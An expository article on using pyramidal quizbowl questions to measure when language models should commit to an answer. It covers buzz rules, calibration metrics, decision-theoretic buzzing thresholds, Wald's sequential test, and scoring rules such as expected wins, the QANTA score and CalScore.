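# Measuring when language models should commit to an answer as evidence arrives

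## How pyramidal quiz questions and buzzing work

Quizbowl is a quiz game for two teams, usually of four players each, played mainly by school and university students in North America. A moderator reads each question aloud, and a player who thinks they know the answer can interrupt by pressing a buzzer. The game grew out of *College Bowl*, an American radio and television programme of the 1950s, and is closely related to the British programme *University Challenge*. Computer scientists began using quizbowl in 2012 as a task for question-answering programs, and now use it with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is useful to them because players must decide when to interrupt. A player who buzzes early may be wrong and lose points, but waiting may let an opponent answer first, so success depends both on knowledge and on judging when that knowledge is enough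 to act on.

### One question from first clue to last

The main type of question is the tossup, a series of clues to a single answer that any player may interrupt. *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) includes one whose answer is Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*. The first clue describes, without using any names, the opera's librettist, who at the premiere played a character whose dying wish is for a glass of wine. To answer from this clue alone, a player has to know that Emanuel Schikaneder wrote the libretto and sang the part of Papageno, the bird-catcher, and has to recall both facts from the mention of wine.

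In the second sentence, this character is told to ring some bells to summon his love. A player who remembers the plot well can now answer without having heard of Schikaneder. The third sentence describes a man who falsely claims to have killed a serpent and ends up with a padlock on his mouth, a scene from early in the first act that many people who have seen a production will remember. Only the fourth sentence includes characters' names: Tamino must undergo tests to rescue Pamina from Sarastro. Anyone who connects those names with the opera can answer without knowing its plot. The last sentence is a request to name, for 10 points, the Mozart opera whose title refers to an enchanted woodwind instrument. Someone who has never seen an opera can work that out if they have heard the title.

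Players call this kind of question pyramidal because its clues run from hardest to easiest. The first clue is the lead-in, the last is the giveaway, and the part the moderator has read so far is a prefix. Five people could all answer this tossup correctly but know very different amounts about *The Magic Flute*. We can distinguish them by their buzz points, the points in the question at which they buzz.

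### The rules

A player may buzz at any word. In a live match, the moderator stops reading immediately. In online play, software reveals the text one word at a time until someone buzzes. Contests between people and computers use the same procedure. The 2026 *Rules Overview* for one such tournament, QANTA ("Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity"), adds images to the text. People see each image while they hear the accompanying words, but computers receive it only after those words are finished, to allow for human reaction time.

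Under the Academic Competition Federation's rules for college play (ACF, 2024), each team gets one answer per tossup, so a wrong answer from one player shuts out their teammates for the rest of it. The moderator rules on the player's first answer, which the player can amend only without pausing and before the ruling, so in practice a buzz is a commitment that can't be taken back.

A correct answer earns 10 points and a bonus, which is a set of further questions worth up to 30 points that only that team can answer. Under the *Gameplay Rules* (2025) of National Academic Quiz Tournaments (NAQT), a question-writing organisation, the first team to interrupt with a wrong answer loses 5 points. If the second team then also interrupts with a wrong answer, it loses nothing, and neither team loses points for a wrong answer once the moderator has read the whole question. The first team's wrong interruption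 also helps its opponents, because the moderator reads them the remaining clues and they can wait for the giveaway without the risk of being beaten to the buzzer.

Some formats also award extra points for early correct answers. The moderator's copy of the question contains a "power mark", and a correct buzz before that mark is worth more. NAQT awards 15 points for one. Official ACF tournaments don't use power marks, but the federation provides rules for other tournaments that want them. Under those rules, players must not know where the mark is while the question is in play. At the national championship of the Partnership for Academic Competition Excellence (PACE), an organiser of high school quizbowl, an early correct answer is worth 20 points. PACE also deducts no points for a wrong interruption there, according to its *Game Format Summary*, so the team only loses its chance at the question.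 A player with the same knowledge and confidence therefore has reason to buzz earlier in some tournaments than in others.

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) staged matches between language models and teams of experienced players under the usual scoring. The answer to one tossup was the self-portraits of Vincent van Gogh. The first clue described an artist who used genetic material from a relative's descendant to clone a certain missing feature, and a later clue mentioned a Japanese print hanging on a yellow wall. OpenAI's GPT-4o interrupted early with "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points. The human team buzzed later with the correct answer and earned 10.

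### Why the clues run from hard to easy

Letting players interrupt would do little to show who knows more if the clues came in any order. If the *Magic Flute* tossup had opened with the enchanted woodwind instrument, nearly everyone would have buzzed within a second or two, and the fastest player would have won without needing to know about Schikaneder's stage career. Rodriguez and colleagues give this as the reason for pyramidal writing, which puts hard clues first so that the player who answers before the others does so because they know more.

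Writers work to keep the clues in order from hardest to easiest. They leave for the end what players call "stock" clues, which have appeared in many earlier questions or feature prominently on the subject's Wikipedia page. Players study old questions before tournaments, so a clue that was obscure a few years ago may be stock today, and writers have to keep looking for new material. The final clue, called the giveaway, has to be easy enough for a team that knows only a little about the subject, because champions and beginners often play on the same set. If nobody answers, the community counts it as the writer's failure. Rodriguez and colleagues note that most computer systems can also answer most questions by the end, so the real challenge is answering earlier. The clues are ordered by how difficult they are for people, which may differ from how difficult they are for machines.

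A second, less obvious convention is that every clue should fit only one answer. The lead-in about the librettist and the glass of wine is obscure, but it describes only *The Magic Flute*. A lead-in about an opera in which a prince must pass a test to win a princess would fit Puccini's *Turandot* just as well. A player who knew both works and answered "Turandot" would have reasoned soundly from the clue but would still lose 5 points. Quizbowl players deride questions that begin with such misleading clues as "neg bait", where a "neg" is a wrong interruption.

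The convention matters for research. If clues were ambiguous, a wrong early answer might be the writer's fault, and a wait might show only that the player had noticed the ambiguity. When each clue identifies the answer for anyone who knows enough, any remaining doubt comes from the limits of the player's knowledge, and the player can be expected to have some idea of how large that doubt is. Sung and colleagues followed this convention in their set of 243 questions, where each of the 1,236 sentences identifies the answer by itself. The writer, a category editor and a head editor reviewed every question for clarity and factual accuracy.

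### The contrast with Jeopardy!

Contestants on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* also use buzzers, but since 1985 they have had to wait until the host finishes reading the clue. Lights beside the game board then show that the buzzers are open. Anyone who has pressed too soon is locked out for a quarter of a second, which is often long enough to lose the chance to answer. The producers wanted viewers at home to be able to play along, which is difficult when a contestant interrupts the clue.

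By the time anyone can buzz, everyone has heard the whole clue, so contestants who know the answer compete on reflexes. Several former contestants told the University of Chicago Magazine that buzzer technique decides games, and one of them guessed that the vast majority of players know 80 to 90 percent of the answers. If that guess is close, many of the races on the show are between people who all know the answer. Buzzing also mattered in the 2011 match in which IBM's system Watson beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that Watson received an electronic signal when the buzzers opened, while Jennings and Rutter had to watch for a light.

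A *Jeopardy!* contestant decides once whether to answer, after seeing the whole clue, and loses the clue's value if wrong. A quizbowl player has to decide after every word whether to buzz, without knowing what the next clue will be or when an opponent will buzz. Players often interrupt the question, accepting a fair number of errors in order to answer early. In the records of online practice games that Rodriguez and colleagues collected, the average player buzzed with about 65 percent of the question revealed and was right about 60 percent of the time.

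### Guesses, confidence and calibration

A player's guess at any prefix is the answer that seems most likely to them, whether or not they give it. To buzz is to interrupt the question and give the guess. Confidence is the probability that the player assigns to the guess being correct. After the second sentence of the *Magic Flute* question, a player might have *The Magic Flute* as a guess with a confidence of 0.6, and keep quiet. After the padlock clue, the guess is the same, the confidence is 0.9, and the player buzzes. People seldom state their confidence as a number, but researchers can ask a language model for one along with its answer, or compute one from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words it produces.

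Confidence is useful for deciding when to buzz only if it matches accuracy, and this match is called calibration. Suppose a model makes ten guesses at ten different prefixes, each with a confidence of 0.7. If seven are correct, the model is well calibrated on this small sample. If it had given the same ten guesses a confidence of 0.9, it would be overconfident, and a player who relied on those confidences to buzz would lose points more often than expected.

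Two standard measures turn this into a score, and for both of them lower is better. Sung and colleagues write them in a notation that suits quiz questions. Let $c_t$ be the model's confidence in its guess at clue $t$, let $g_t$ be 1 if that guess is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $N$ be the number of clues in the whole set of questions. Expected calibration error sorts the guesses into bins by confidence, ten in their case, and compares the number of correct guesses in each bin $B_m$ with the number that the confidences would predict:

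$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\Bigl|\sum_{t\in B_m}(c_t-g_t)\Bigr|$$

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, takes each guess separately and averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(c_t-g_t)^2$$

In the example, a model that gives each of ten guesses a confidence of 0.7 and gets seven right has an expected calibration error of 0, because its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that gives the same guesses a confidence of 0.9 has an error of 0.2. Their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.25. A third model makes the same guesses but gives a confidence of 1 to the seven correct ones and 0 to the three wrong ones. Its expected calibration error is also 0, but it is much more useful for deciding when to buzz than a model with constant confidence, because its confidence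 separates the correct guesses from the wrong ones. The Brier score reflects this difference, since it is 0 for the third model and 0.21 for the first.

Neither formula depends on the order of the clues, so shuffling them along with their guesses and confidences leaves both scores unchanged. A model that is overconfident on the lead-in can therefore get the same scores as one that is equally overconfident on the giveaway, even though the first would lose points that the second would keep.

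### Why ordinary benchmarks cannot observe timing

An ordinary question-answering benchmark gives the model the complete question and records one answer. In quizbowl terms, it tests only the longest prefix. Das and Provath (2026), describing their entry to the 2026 QANTA competition in *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning*, note that a system given the full context from the start never has to decide whether it has enough evidence. A model that would have recognised *The Magic Flute* from the wine gets the same mark as one that needed the woodwind instrument, or one that would have answered with the wrong opera after the first sentence and lost the question.

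Some benchmarks let a model decline to answer, which researchers call selective question answering. The results then partly reflect the model's confidence, but, as in *Jeopardy!*, the model chooses only once per question whether to answer or pass. Sung and colleagues argue that incremental questions offer more detail because each clue adds information and creates a separate decision point. Only a test with such steps can show whether a model times its answer well, which loosely means answering when waiting for another clue is no longer worthwhile.

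GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, guessed correctly on about 7 percent of their questions after a fifth of the clues, about 31 percent after three fifths, and about 52 percent after all of them. An ordinary benchmark would have reported only the last figure. All three figures measure only how often the model could have answered correctly at each stage. To find out whether it would have buzzed on the correct guesses and kept quiet on the others, an experimenter has to make it choose between answering and waiting at every prefix.

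## What it means to commit at the right point

A player who has a guess after two clues can answer at once or wait for the third. To choose well, the player has to estimate how likely the guess is to be right, how much the coming clues would help, and how likely an opponent is to answer in the meantime. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, combines these estimates to compare answering now with waiting.

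### The choice at each word

Rodriguez and colleagues treat buzzing as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices in which the current state contains everything that bears on what happens next. Here the state consists of the words revealed so far, the player's current guess, and which player, if any, has already buzzed with a wrong answer. The player can either buzz or wait for one more word. The player receives points only when the tossup is over, and the outcome depends on who answers correctly first. Rodriguez and colleagues treat the opponent, like the clues, as part of the environment.

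Let $p$ be the player's confidence in the current guess, $G$ the points gained for a correct answer and $L$ the points lost for a wrong one. The best expected score from a state $s$ is then

$$V(s)=\max\bigl\{\,pG-(1-p)L,\;\; \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\,\bigr\}$$

The first term is the expected score from buzzing now. The second is the value of waiting, an average over the states $s'$ that might come next. If an opponent answers correctly in the meantime, $V(s')$ is zero. The right action is the one with the larger term.

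$V$ appears on both sides of the equation because a player who waits for one word may then wait for another. Finding the best action early in a question therefore requires working backwards from the end. Under the usual rules, a wrong answer after the last word carries no penalty, so the player should always guess at that point.

### Break-even confidence

Buzzing has an expected score of zero when $pG=(1-p)L$, which gives the break-even confidence:

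$$p^*=\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong interruption loses 5, answering breaks even when the chance of being right is 5/15, or one third. A guess that is right two times in five therefore gains points on average. Before a power mark, where a correct answer earns 15, the break-even chance falls to one quarter. It is zero where a wrong interruption carries no penalty, as at PACE's national championship.

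On *Jeopardy!* a contestant gains as much for a right answer as they lose for a wrong one, so the break-even confidence is 50 percent. IBM's engineers set Watson's threshold close to that in most situations, according to *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014). They reasoned that at 50 percent Watson's expected score was the same whether or not it buzzed, but that staying silent gave its opponents a better chance to score. In later simulations, an even lower threshold worked better early in the game. The engineers still thought 50 percent may have been prudent, because Watson was slightly overconfident in that range and many of its wrong answers revealed the correct answer to the other contestants.

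Near the end of a game, the best threshold could be far from 50 percent. In one practice match, Watson had 28,000 dollars, its opponents had 13,500 and 12,800, and the last clue before the final round was worth 800. A correct answer would have secured the win, and a wrong one would have left Watson no worse off than staying silent, so the best threshold was zero. A player who wants to win the match may therefore need to buzz at a confidence that would lose points on average. The calculations below assume that the player wants to maximize points.

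The break-even formula also leaves out the advantage a wrong buzz gives the opponent. Rodriguez and colleagues note that this may set the player's team back another 10 points. If the opponent always collects those points, the effective loss is 15 points and the break-even confidence rises to 15/25, or 60 percent.

### Why passing break-even is not enough

A player who counts only their own points should never buzz below the break-even confidence, since not answering scores zero. Above it, buzzing is better than never answering but may be worse than answering later.

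Suppose a player has narrowed the answer down to *The Magic Flute* and *Turandot*, and gives each a probability of 50 percent. The next clue will identify the right one with 90 percent reliability. Buzzing now has an expected score of

$$0.5\times 10-0.5\times 5=2.5$$

If the player waits for the next clue and then buzzes, the expected score is $0.9\times10-0.1\times5=8.5$. But an opponent may answer correctly first, leaving the player with nothing. If the probability of this is $q$, waiting is worth $8.5(1-q)$, which is more than the 2.5 expected from buzzing now as long as $q$ is below about 71 percent. The player should therefore wait unless an opponent is very likely to answer during the next clue, even though the player's confidence is already well above the break-even level of one third.

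The numbers change if the player cares about the margin between the teams. Suppose the opponent always picks up 10 points after a wrong buzz. Buzzing now then changes the expected margin by $0.5\times10-0.5\times15=-2.5$. Waiting changes it by $7.5(1-q)-10q$, because an opponent who answers first gains 10. Waiting is now better only if $q$ is below about 57 percent. If $q$ is 80 percent, both actions reduce the expected margin, but buzzing at 50 percent reduces it less, even though the player needs 60 percent to break even.

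Looking only one clue ahead can also be a mistake. Suppose the next clue concerns a singer the player has never heard of, the clue after it is useful, and an opponent has a 20 percent chance of answering first during each clue. Buzzing now yields 2.5 points on average, buzzing after the next clue yields 2, and buzzing after both yields $8.5\times0.8^2$, or about 5.4. A player who compared only the first two options would buzz now and give up nearly 3 points on average.

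### Three standards for the right point

To grade a buzz, researchers need a standard for when it should have come, and one standard is the first correct guess. Rodriguez and colleagues imagine a buzzer that has perfect information about whether its current guess is correct but none about its opponent. They call its policy of buzzing as soon as the guess is correct "locally optimal".

They found this standard too demanding for evaluating real systems, because a program can guess the correct answer by chance and then switch to several others before returning to it. They therefore used the stable correct point, the first prefix from which the guess is correct and stays correct. To find it, one works backwards from the end of the question until the guess is wrong, then takes the prefix just after that.

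Under the remaining standard, a buzz is right if its expected score, given only what was known at the time, was at least as high as that of any plan that involved waiting.

These standards can disagree sharply when a model makes a lucky early guess. Suppose a model doesn't recognise Schikaneder from the lead-in about the librettist and the glass of wine. It considers five famous operas equally likely, picks *The Magic Flute*, and keeps that guess through every later clue. The first correct guess and the stable correct point both fall at the lead-in, so a buzz there would be perfect under both standards. Yet the model's confidence was only 20 percent, so its expected score was $0.2\times10-0.8\times5=-2$. If it buzzed this way on a hundred such questions, it would lose about 200 points.

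If the model had switched to *Turandot* at the second clue and returned to the correct answer at the third, the stable correct point would have moved to the third clue. Requiring stability excludes some lucky guesses, but only those the model later abandons. Both standards can be applied only in hindsight, because they require the correct answer, and stability also requires the model's later guesses.

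Hindsight can also be too harsh. A model that buzzes with a well-founded confidence of 90 percent will be wrong one time in ten. When it is wrong, both hindsight standards count the buzz as premature, even if buzzing was the correct decision because an opponent was likely to answer during the next clue.

The hindsight standards remain popular because a researcher can compute them from a list of guesses and an answer key, and can use the result as a label when training a buzzer. The other standard requires the player's confidence, a forecast of how the next clues would change it, and an estimate of when opponents will answer. Researchers who make different assumptions about the opponents can disagree about whether the same buzz was right.

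### Opponents who make mistakes

Waiting can also help a player when the opponent answers wrongly. Rodriguez and colleagues describe an "omnipotent" buzzer that has advance access to its opponent's actions. When the opponent is about to answer wrongly, this buzzer delays even if its own guess is already correct. The opponent loses points, and the buzzer can then answer the question.

An ordinary player can't know this in advance but may know how often an opponent is wrong. For example, the player with two operas at 50 percent each might face an opponent who is certain to buzz during the next clue. If the opponent is right 60 percent of the time, about the average in the online practice records, waiting is worth $0.4\times10=4$ points, assuming the player can answer from the giveaway. That is more than the 2.5 points from buzzing now. Against an opponent who is right 80 percent of the time,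 waiting is worth only 2 points, so the player should buzz.

*Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) tested how much knowledge about an opponent helps. The study used questions and human buzzes from Protobowl, a website for playing quizbowl online, to train several programs to decide when to buzz. All received guesses from the same question-answering model. One program ignored opponents. Its training rewarded buzzing on correct guesses and waiting on wrong ones, with the rewards set so that buzzing was worthwhile above 60 percent confidence. Others also received the opponent's record, including their average buzz point and error rate.

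The program that ignored opponents averaged 0.80 points per question, and one of the programs that used the opponent's record averaged 1.29. Both lost an average of 0.46 points against players who usually buzzed in the first quarter of a question. The difference came mainly against cautious players, who usually buzzed in the last quarter. Against them, the program that ignored opponents buzzed wrongly on 38 percent of questions and lost 1.97 points on average, while the other buzzed wrongly on 22 percent and gained 0.56. In one example, the program that used the opponent's record waited longer once its opponent had answered wrongly and could no longer buzz, while the other programs still buzzed quickly.

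Every program, including those that knew the opponent, lost points on average against players who buzzed between halfway and three quarters of the way through. The humans' buzzes came from records, so the players couldn't respond to the programs as they can in live play. Rodriguez and colleagues report that human opponents usually adapted to how their system played, and that the system was at first weak on popular culture. When both sides adapt, no single buzz point is right against everyone, because the best time to buzz depends on the other side's policy.

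### Wald's test

The classical theory of when to stop gathering evidence comes from Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked during the Second World War on ways to inspect manufactured goods using fewer samples. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) sets out his sequential probability ratio test. A companion paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), describes the general rule, which is to accumulate cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator decides beforehand how much risk of each kind of error is acceptable.

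The test compares two hypotheses. After each observation, one asks how many times more probable that observation is under the first hypothesis than under the second, and multiplies the answers together. If the running product climbs above an upper limit, the investigator accepts the first hypothesis. If it drops below a lower limit, the investigator accepts the second. Between the limits, sampling continues. For error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the limits are approximately

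$$\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With both error rates at 5 percent, the upper limit is $0.95/0.05=19$ and the lower is 1/19. Suppose two answers start at even odds and each clue triples the odds in favour of the first. The odds go from 1 to 3, then 9, then 27, which is above 19, so the test stops after three clues, at a confidence of about 96 percent. If one of those clues had pointed the other way, it would have divided the odds by three, and the test would have needed two more clues.

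Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average. The proof assumes two simple hypotheses and independent observations from the same distribution, and it takes the acceptable error rates as given. A quiz player isn't given an acceptable error rate and has to work out the right level of confidence from the points at stake and the chance of losing the question.

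We can calculate that level for the same clues if we assume that they never run out and that each clue points to the correct answer three times out of four, so it triples the odds of the answer it points to. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 5, and an opponent has a fixed chance of answering correctly during each clue. Solving the equation for $V(s)$ under these assumptions gives the following approximate policy, where a "lead" is the number of clues for the favoured answer minus the number against it.

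| Chance that an opponent answers during each clue | Lead at which to buzz | Confidence at the buzz |
|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | 0 clues | 50% |
| 15% to 60% | 1 clue | 75% |
| 5% to 15% | 2 clues | 90% |
| Below 5% | 3 clues or more | 96% or more |

Wald's three clues are therefore right for a quiz player only when opponents are slow. One reason to stop earlier is that a clue can raise confidence without being worth waiting for. At a lead of two clues, the next one either raises the player's confidence from 90 to 96 percent or lowers it to 75 percent, for an average of 90 percent. The guess stays the same either way, so waiting for that one clue gains nothing on average and gives an opponent a chance to answer first. Waiting is worthwhile only if the player is willing to hear enough further clues that the guess might change.

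In a real tossup, the risk that an opponent answers first changes over time. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu proved that when a decision must be made before an unknown deadline, the level of certainty needed to commit should fall over time for many types of deadline. Their result requires the penalty for missing the deadline to be at least half the penalty for an error. Quizbowl meets this condition because, compared with answering correctly, a player loses 10 points by being beaten to the question and 15 by answering wrongly.

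An opponent's buzz works much like such a deadline, but two assumptions of the proof fail in quizbowl. Frazier and Yu assume that the deadline is independent of the evidence, but an opponent hears the same clues and tends to buzz after the helpful ones. They also assume that every observation is equally informative on average, but the clues in a pyramidal question get easier. An easy clue just ahead is a reason to wait, and their model doesn't include it. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a player should always require less confidence to buzz as the question goes on.

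Statisticians are still extending Wald's theory. *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation* (Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz, 2025) analyzes a decision maker who chooses which test to run next without knowing exactly what it will cost, and who may abandon it partway through. A quiz player has less control because the question writer has already fixed the clues and their order.

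### Abstention, early classification and calibration

Deciding when to commit differs from abstention, the single choice between answering and passing that some benchmarks offer. If a correct answer gains 10 points and a wrong one loses 5, a system facing that single choice should answer whenever its confidence is above one third. A quiz player who is 40 percent confident may do better to wait, because they can choose again after the next word, with more evidence. Rodriguez and colleagues note that quizbowl also differs from ordinary tests of when to answer because the expected gains and losses keep changing during the question. A model could therefore be very good at choosing which questions to skip and still time its answers poorly.

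Early classification of time series is a more closely related problem. A system receives measurements one after another, such as a hospital patient's vital signs, and has to classify the series before it is complete. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, define the cost of a decision as the cost of any misclassification plus a cost of delay, which usually grows with time. The best moment to decide is the one with the lowest total cost, but finding it requires the whole series. As *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* (2020) points out, waiting for the whole series would defeat the purpose, so a system has to estimate future costs and commit when the present moment looks best.

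In their survey, Renault and colleagues distinguish "myopic" methods, which look only at the evidence so far, from methods that anticipate what is likely to come. Most published methods are myopic and rely on confidence. The simplest answers as soon as confidence passes a fixed threshold, and they include it among three basic rules that often do surprisingly well. A fixed threshold may be good enough when evidence arrives in a regular way, even though it doesn't account for the value of waiting.

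The survey also found that a test of timing can give a system information from the future. Many standard datasets rescale each series using its overall average and spread, which nobody could know until the series was complete. A system tested on them has an advantage that it wouldn't have in use.

Quizbowl differs from early classification mainly in the source of the penalty for delay. In early classification, the designer usually sets the penalty as a function of time, while in quizbowl it comes from opponents, who may adapt or make mistakes. Some versions of early classification also allow decisions to be revised. *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (2021) adds a penalty for each revision. When that penalty is small, an early answer risks little, so there is less reason to wait for certainty. A buzz can't be revised, so a player has to allow for the full consequences of being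 wrong.

Calibration concerns only whether $p$ is accurate. An accurate $p$ helps a player work out the expected score from buzzing now, but the value of waiting also depends on future clues and opponents. Poor calibration doesn't always lead to bad timing. If a model reports 90 percent whenever its guesses are right 60 percent of the time, and the distortion is the same throughout the question, a researcher can correct for it by setting a higher threshold. No single threshold will work if the model is overconfident only on early clues.

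A perfectly calibrated model can still answer at the wrong time. Suppose two models each face a hundred questions like the one with the two operas, with a 20 percent chance each time that an opponent answers during the next clue. The first model buzzes immediately with 50 percent confidence and is right half the time. The second waits for the clue and, if no opponent has answered, buzzes with 90 percent confidence and is right nine times out of ten. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first would score an average of 250 points and the second 680. If faster opponents raised the risk to 80 percent, the first would still average 250 points, but the second would average only 170.

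## Scoring rules that penalize early wrong answers

To compare systems on timing, researchers have to turn guesses, confidences and buzzes into a score. The rules they have proposed differ mainly in how much they penalize a wrong buzz and whether they count stated confidence.

In a small example, two models receive the same five clues and make the same guesses. Each buzzes the first time its confidence is above 0.5.

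| Clue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess of both models | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |
| Model A's confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Model B's confidence | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Human buzz curve | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The human buzz curve is the share of human players who have answered correctly by each clue. Model A's confidence is close to 100% from the start, so it buzzes on the first clue, but its answer is wrong, while Model B buzzes on the third clue and answers correctly.

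### Tournament points

Under the usual tournament rules, Model A loses 5 points, and Model B gains 10 if no opponent answers first. These are the stakes players face, but they are a poor way to compare systems that have played different people. Model B would have scored nothing against someone who knew the answer after two clues. Points also leave out most of the information in the models' confidences. Model A would have lost the same 5 points if its confidence on the first clue had been 0.51.

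Without opponents, a scoring rule has to penalize waiting in some other way. Sung and colleagues surveyed fifteen players, who entered a guess after each clue and indicated whether they would buzz. A correct buzz earned $20-20f$ points, where $f$ is the fraction of the clues seen, and a wrong one lost 5. Under this rule, Model A would score −5 and Model B would score 8. Buzzing gains points on average only if the player's confidence is above $1/(5-4f)$. This threshold rises from 20 percent at the start to 38 percent after three fifths of the clues, and reaches 100 percent at the end, when a correct answer earns nothing. A player who is 90 percent sure after the last clue should therefore answer in a match but not in the survey.

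### Expected wins

Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to compare their systems with people but lacked records of human play for some of their test questions. Their measure, expected wins, estimates the chance that a system would beat an average player on an average question. From the games they did have, they calculated

$$\pi(t)=1-\frac{N_t}{N}$$

Each record covers one player on one question. $N$ is the number of records, and $N_t$ is the number in which the player had answered correctly by position $t$. A correct buzz at $t$ earns $\pi(t)$, the estimated chance that the human has not already won.

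They then fitted a smooth curve to these values. The printed equation for the curve lacks the constant 1 that the definition implies, since nobody has answered at the very start. With the constant restored, it is

$$\pi(t)=1+0.0775t-1.278t^2+0.588t^3$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1 over the question. A correct buzz is worth about 0.79 halfway through and 0.39 at the end. It is still worth something at the end because many players never answer correctly. Without the constant, a correct buzz halfway through would be worth −0.21. Rodriguez and colleagues report positive expected wins for their systems, so the error is probably only in the printed equation, which Sung and colleagues later reproduced.

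In the example, Model A has 0 expected wins because its buzz is wrong. Model B has 0.7, because 30 percent of the human players have answered by the third clue. These figures count only the first buzz. The published formula instead adds credit at every position where the guess is correct, so a model that drops a correct guess and later returns to it gets credit twice. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore defined a stable variant, which gives credit only from the stable correct point onward.

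Both versions can also score the guesses alone, by replacing the model's buzzing decisions with a hypothetical buzzer that buzzes only when the guess is right. Models A and B would then both score 0.7, since their guesses are identical. To measure timing, the researcher has to use each model's actual buzzes.

Expected wins gives a wrong buzz the same score as no buzz. A wrong buzz forfeits only the chance to answer correctly later, so a system can raise its score by guessing early. Suppose a model is 25 percent sure after a fifth of the question and expects to be only 50 percent sure at the end. By the fitted curve, buzzing now earns $0.25\times0.97$, or 0.24 expected wins, while waiting until the end earns $0.5\times0.39$, or 0.19. Under tournament rules, the early buzz loses about 1.2 points on average and the late one gains about 1.9, because a wrong answer at the end carries no penalty.

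Expected wins and quizbowl score also diverged in Rodriguez and colleagues' tests. Their best trained buzzer had expected wins of 0.302, compared with 0.502 for a buzzer with perfect information about the guesses, but its quizbowl score was −1.01. The average curve adds another distortion because questions vary in difficulty. The researchers found that expected wins gave too much credit for early buzzes on the ten questions with the most human records.

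Sung and colleagues used expected wins to choose the confidence thresholds at which language models would buzz against people. In the matches, however, a wrong interruption lost 5 points. A threshold chosen without accounting for that penalty is likely too low, which may partly explain why several players found GPT-4 "too aggressive".

### The QANTA expected score

The QANTA competition's scoring rule adds the missing penalty. Under its leaderboard manual (QANTA, 2026), a system scores 1 point for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong buzz and 0 for not buzzing. The scoring program simulates a contest against recorded human buzz points, and the system gains or loses points only if it buzzes before the human.

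If $h$ is the share of humans who have already answered and $p$ is the chance that the system's guess is right, a buzz has an expected score of

$$(1-h)\bigl(p-0.5(1-p)\bigr)$$

In the example, Model A scores −0.5 and Model B scores 0.7. The payoffs are tournament points divided by ten, so the break-even confidence is again one third. The human curve changes how much a buzz is worth but not the break-even confidence.

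The penalty also affects when to buzz. Suppose Model B's confidences are accurate over many questions like this one, and it can choose in advance which clue to buzz on. Buzzing on the third clue gives it $0.7\times0.6=0.42$ expected wins, and buzzing on the fourth gives only $0.4\times0.8=0.32$. Under the QANTA rule, however, both clues have an expected score of 0.28. By waiting for the fourth clue, Model B loses some chances to answer first but avoids enough wrong buzzes to make up for them.

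The manual's scoring still differs from a real match in two ways. It penalizes wrong answers even after the last clue, so a system that is 20 percent sure at the end should stay silent, whereas a human player can guess without penalty. It also doesn't count the points an opponent may gain after a wrong buzz. A system that plays well under this rule may therefore be too cautious at the end of a real question and too bold earlier.

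A system that never buzzes scores 0, and at least two tossup entries on the 2026 leaderboard scored lower. The leaderboard therefore also lists how often each system buzzes and how often it is right when it does.

### CalScore

The rules above give no credit for a well-judged confidence that doesn't lead to a buzz. CalScore, which Sung and colleagues introduced in the GRACE study, instead uses the confidence after every clue:

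$$\text{CalScore}=1-r\bigl(\mathbb{E}_t[(1-h_t)\,g_t\,c_t]\bigr)$$

As in the Brier score, $c_t$ is the model's confidence after clue $t$ and $g_t$ is 1 for a correct guess, but $g_t$ is −1 rather than 0 for a wrong one. Because $h_t$ is the share of humans who have answered correctly by clue $t$, the weight $1-h_t$ makes early clues count more. $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the clues in the question, and $r$ rescales that average from $[-1, 1]$ to $[0, 1]$. A lower CalScore is better, and a model's overall score is its average across questions.

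The obvious way to rescale the average would be $r(x)=(x+1)/2$, but the paper's appendix uses a slightly curved function:

$$r(x)=\frac{\sigma(x)-\sigma(-1)}{\sigma(1)-\sigma(-1)},\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The difference between the straight line and the curve is small. In the example, the weighted average is −0.125 for Model A and 0.055 for Model B. The straight line gives CalScores of 0.56 and 0.47, and the curve gives 0.57 and 0.47.

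The definition of $h_t$ matters more, and the paper gives two in different passages. The one used here is the share of humans who have answered correctly so far. The other is the number of correct human buzzes so far divided by all human buzzes so far. Suppose one of seventeen teams has buzzed by the second clue, and it answered correctly. Then $h_t$ is 1/17 under the first definition, which gives the clue nearly full weight, and 1 under the second, which gives it none.

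Sung and colleagues also calculated an unadjusted version without the human weights. All six language models they tested did worse on CalScore than on this version. They interpreted the gap as evidence of errors that other measures overlook, but the formula can produce such a gap without any errors. CalScore is worse than the unadjusted version on a question whenever the average of $h_tg_tc_t$ is positive, which happens when a model is confidently right on late clues that many humans have also answered. A model that was right and fully confident on all five clues of the example would have an unadjusted error of 0 but a CalScore of about 0.17.

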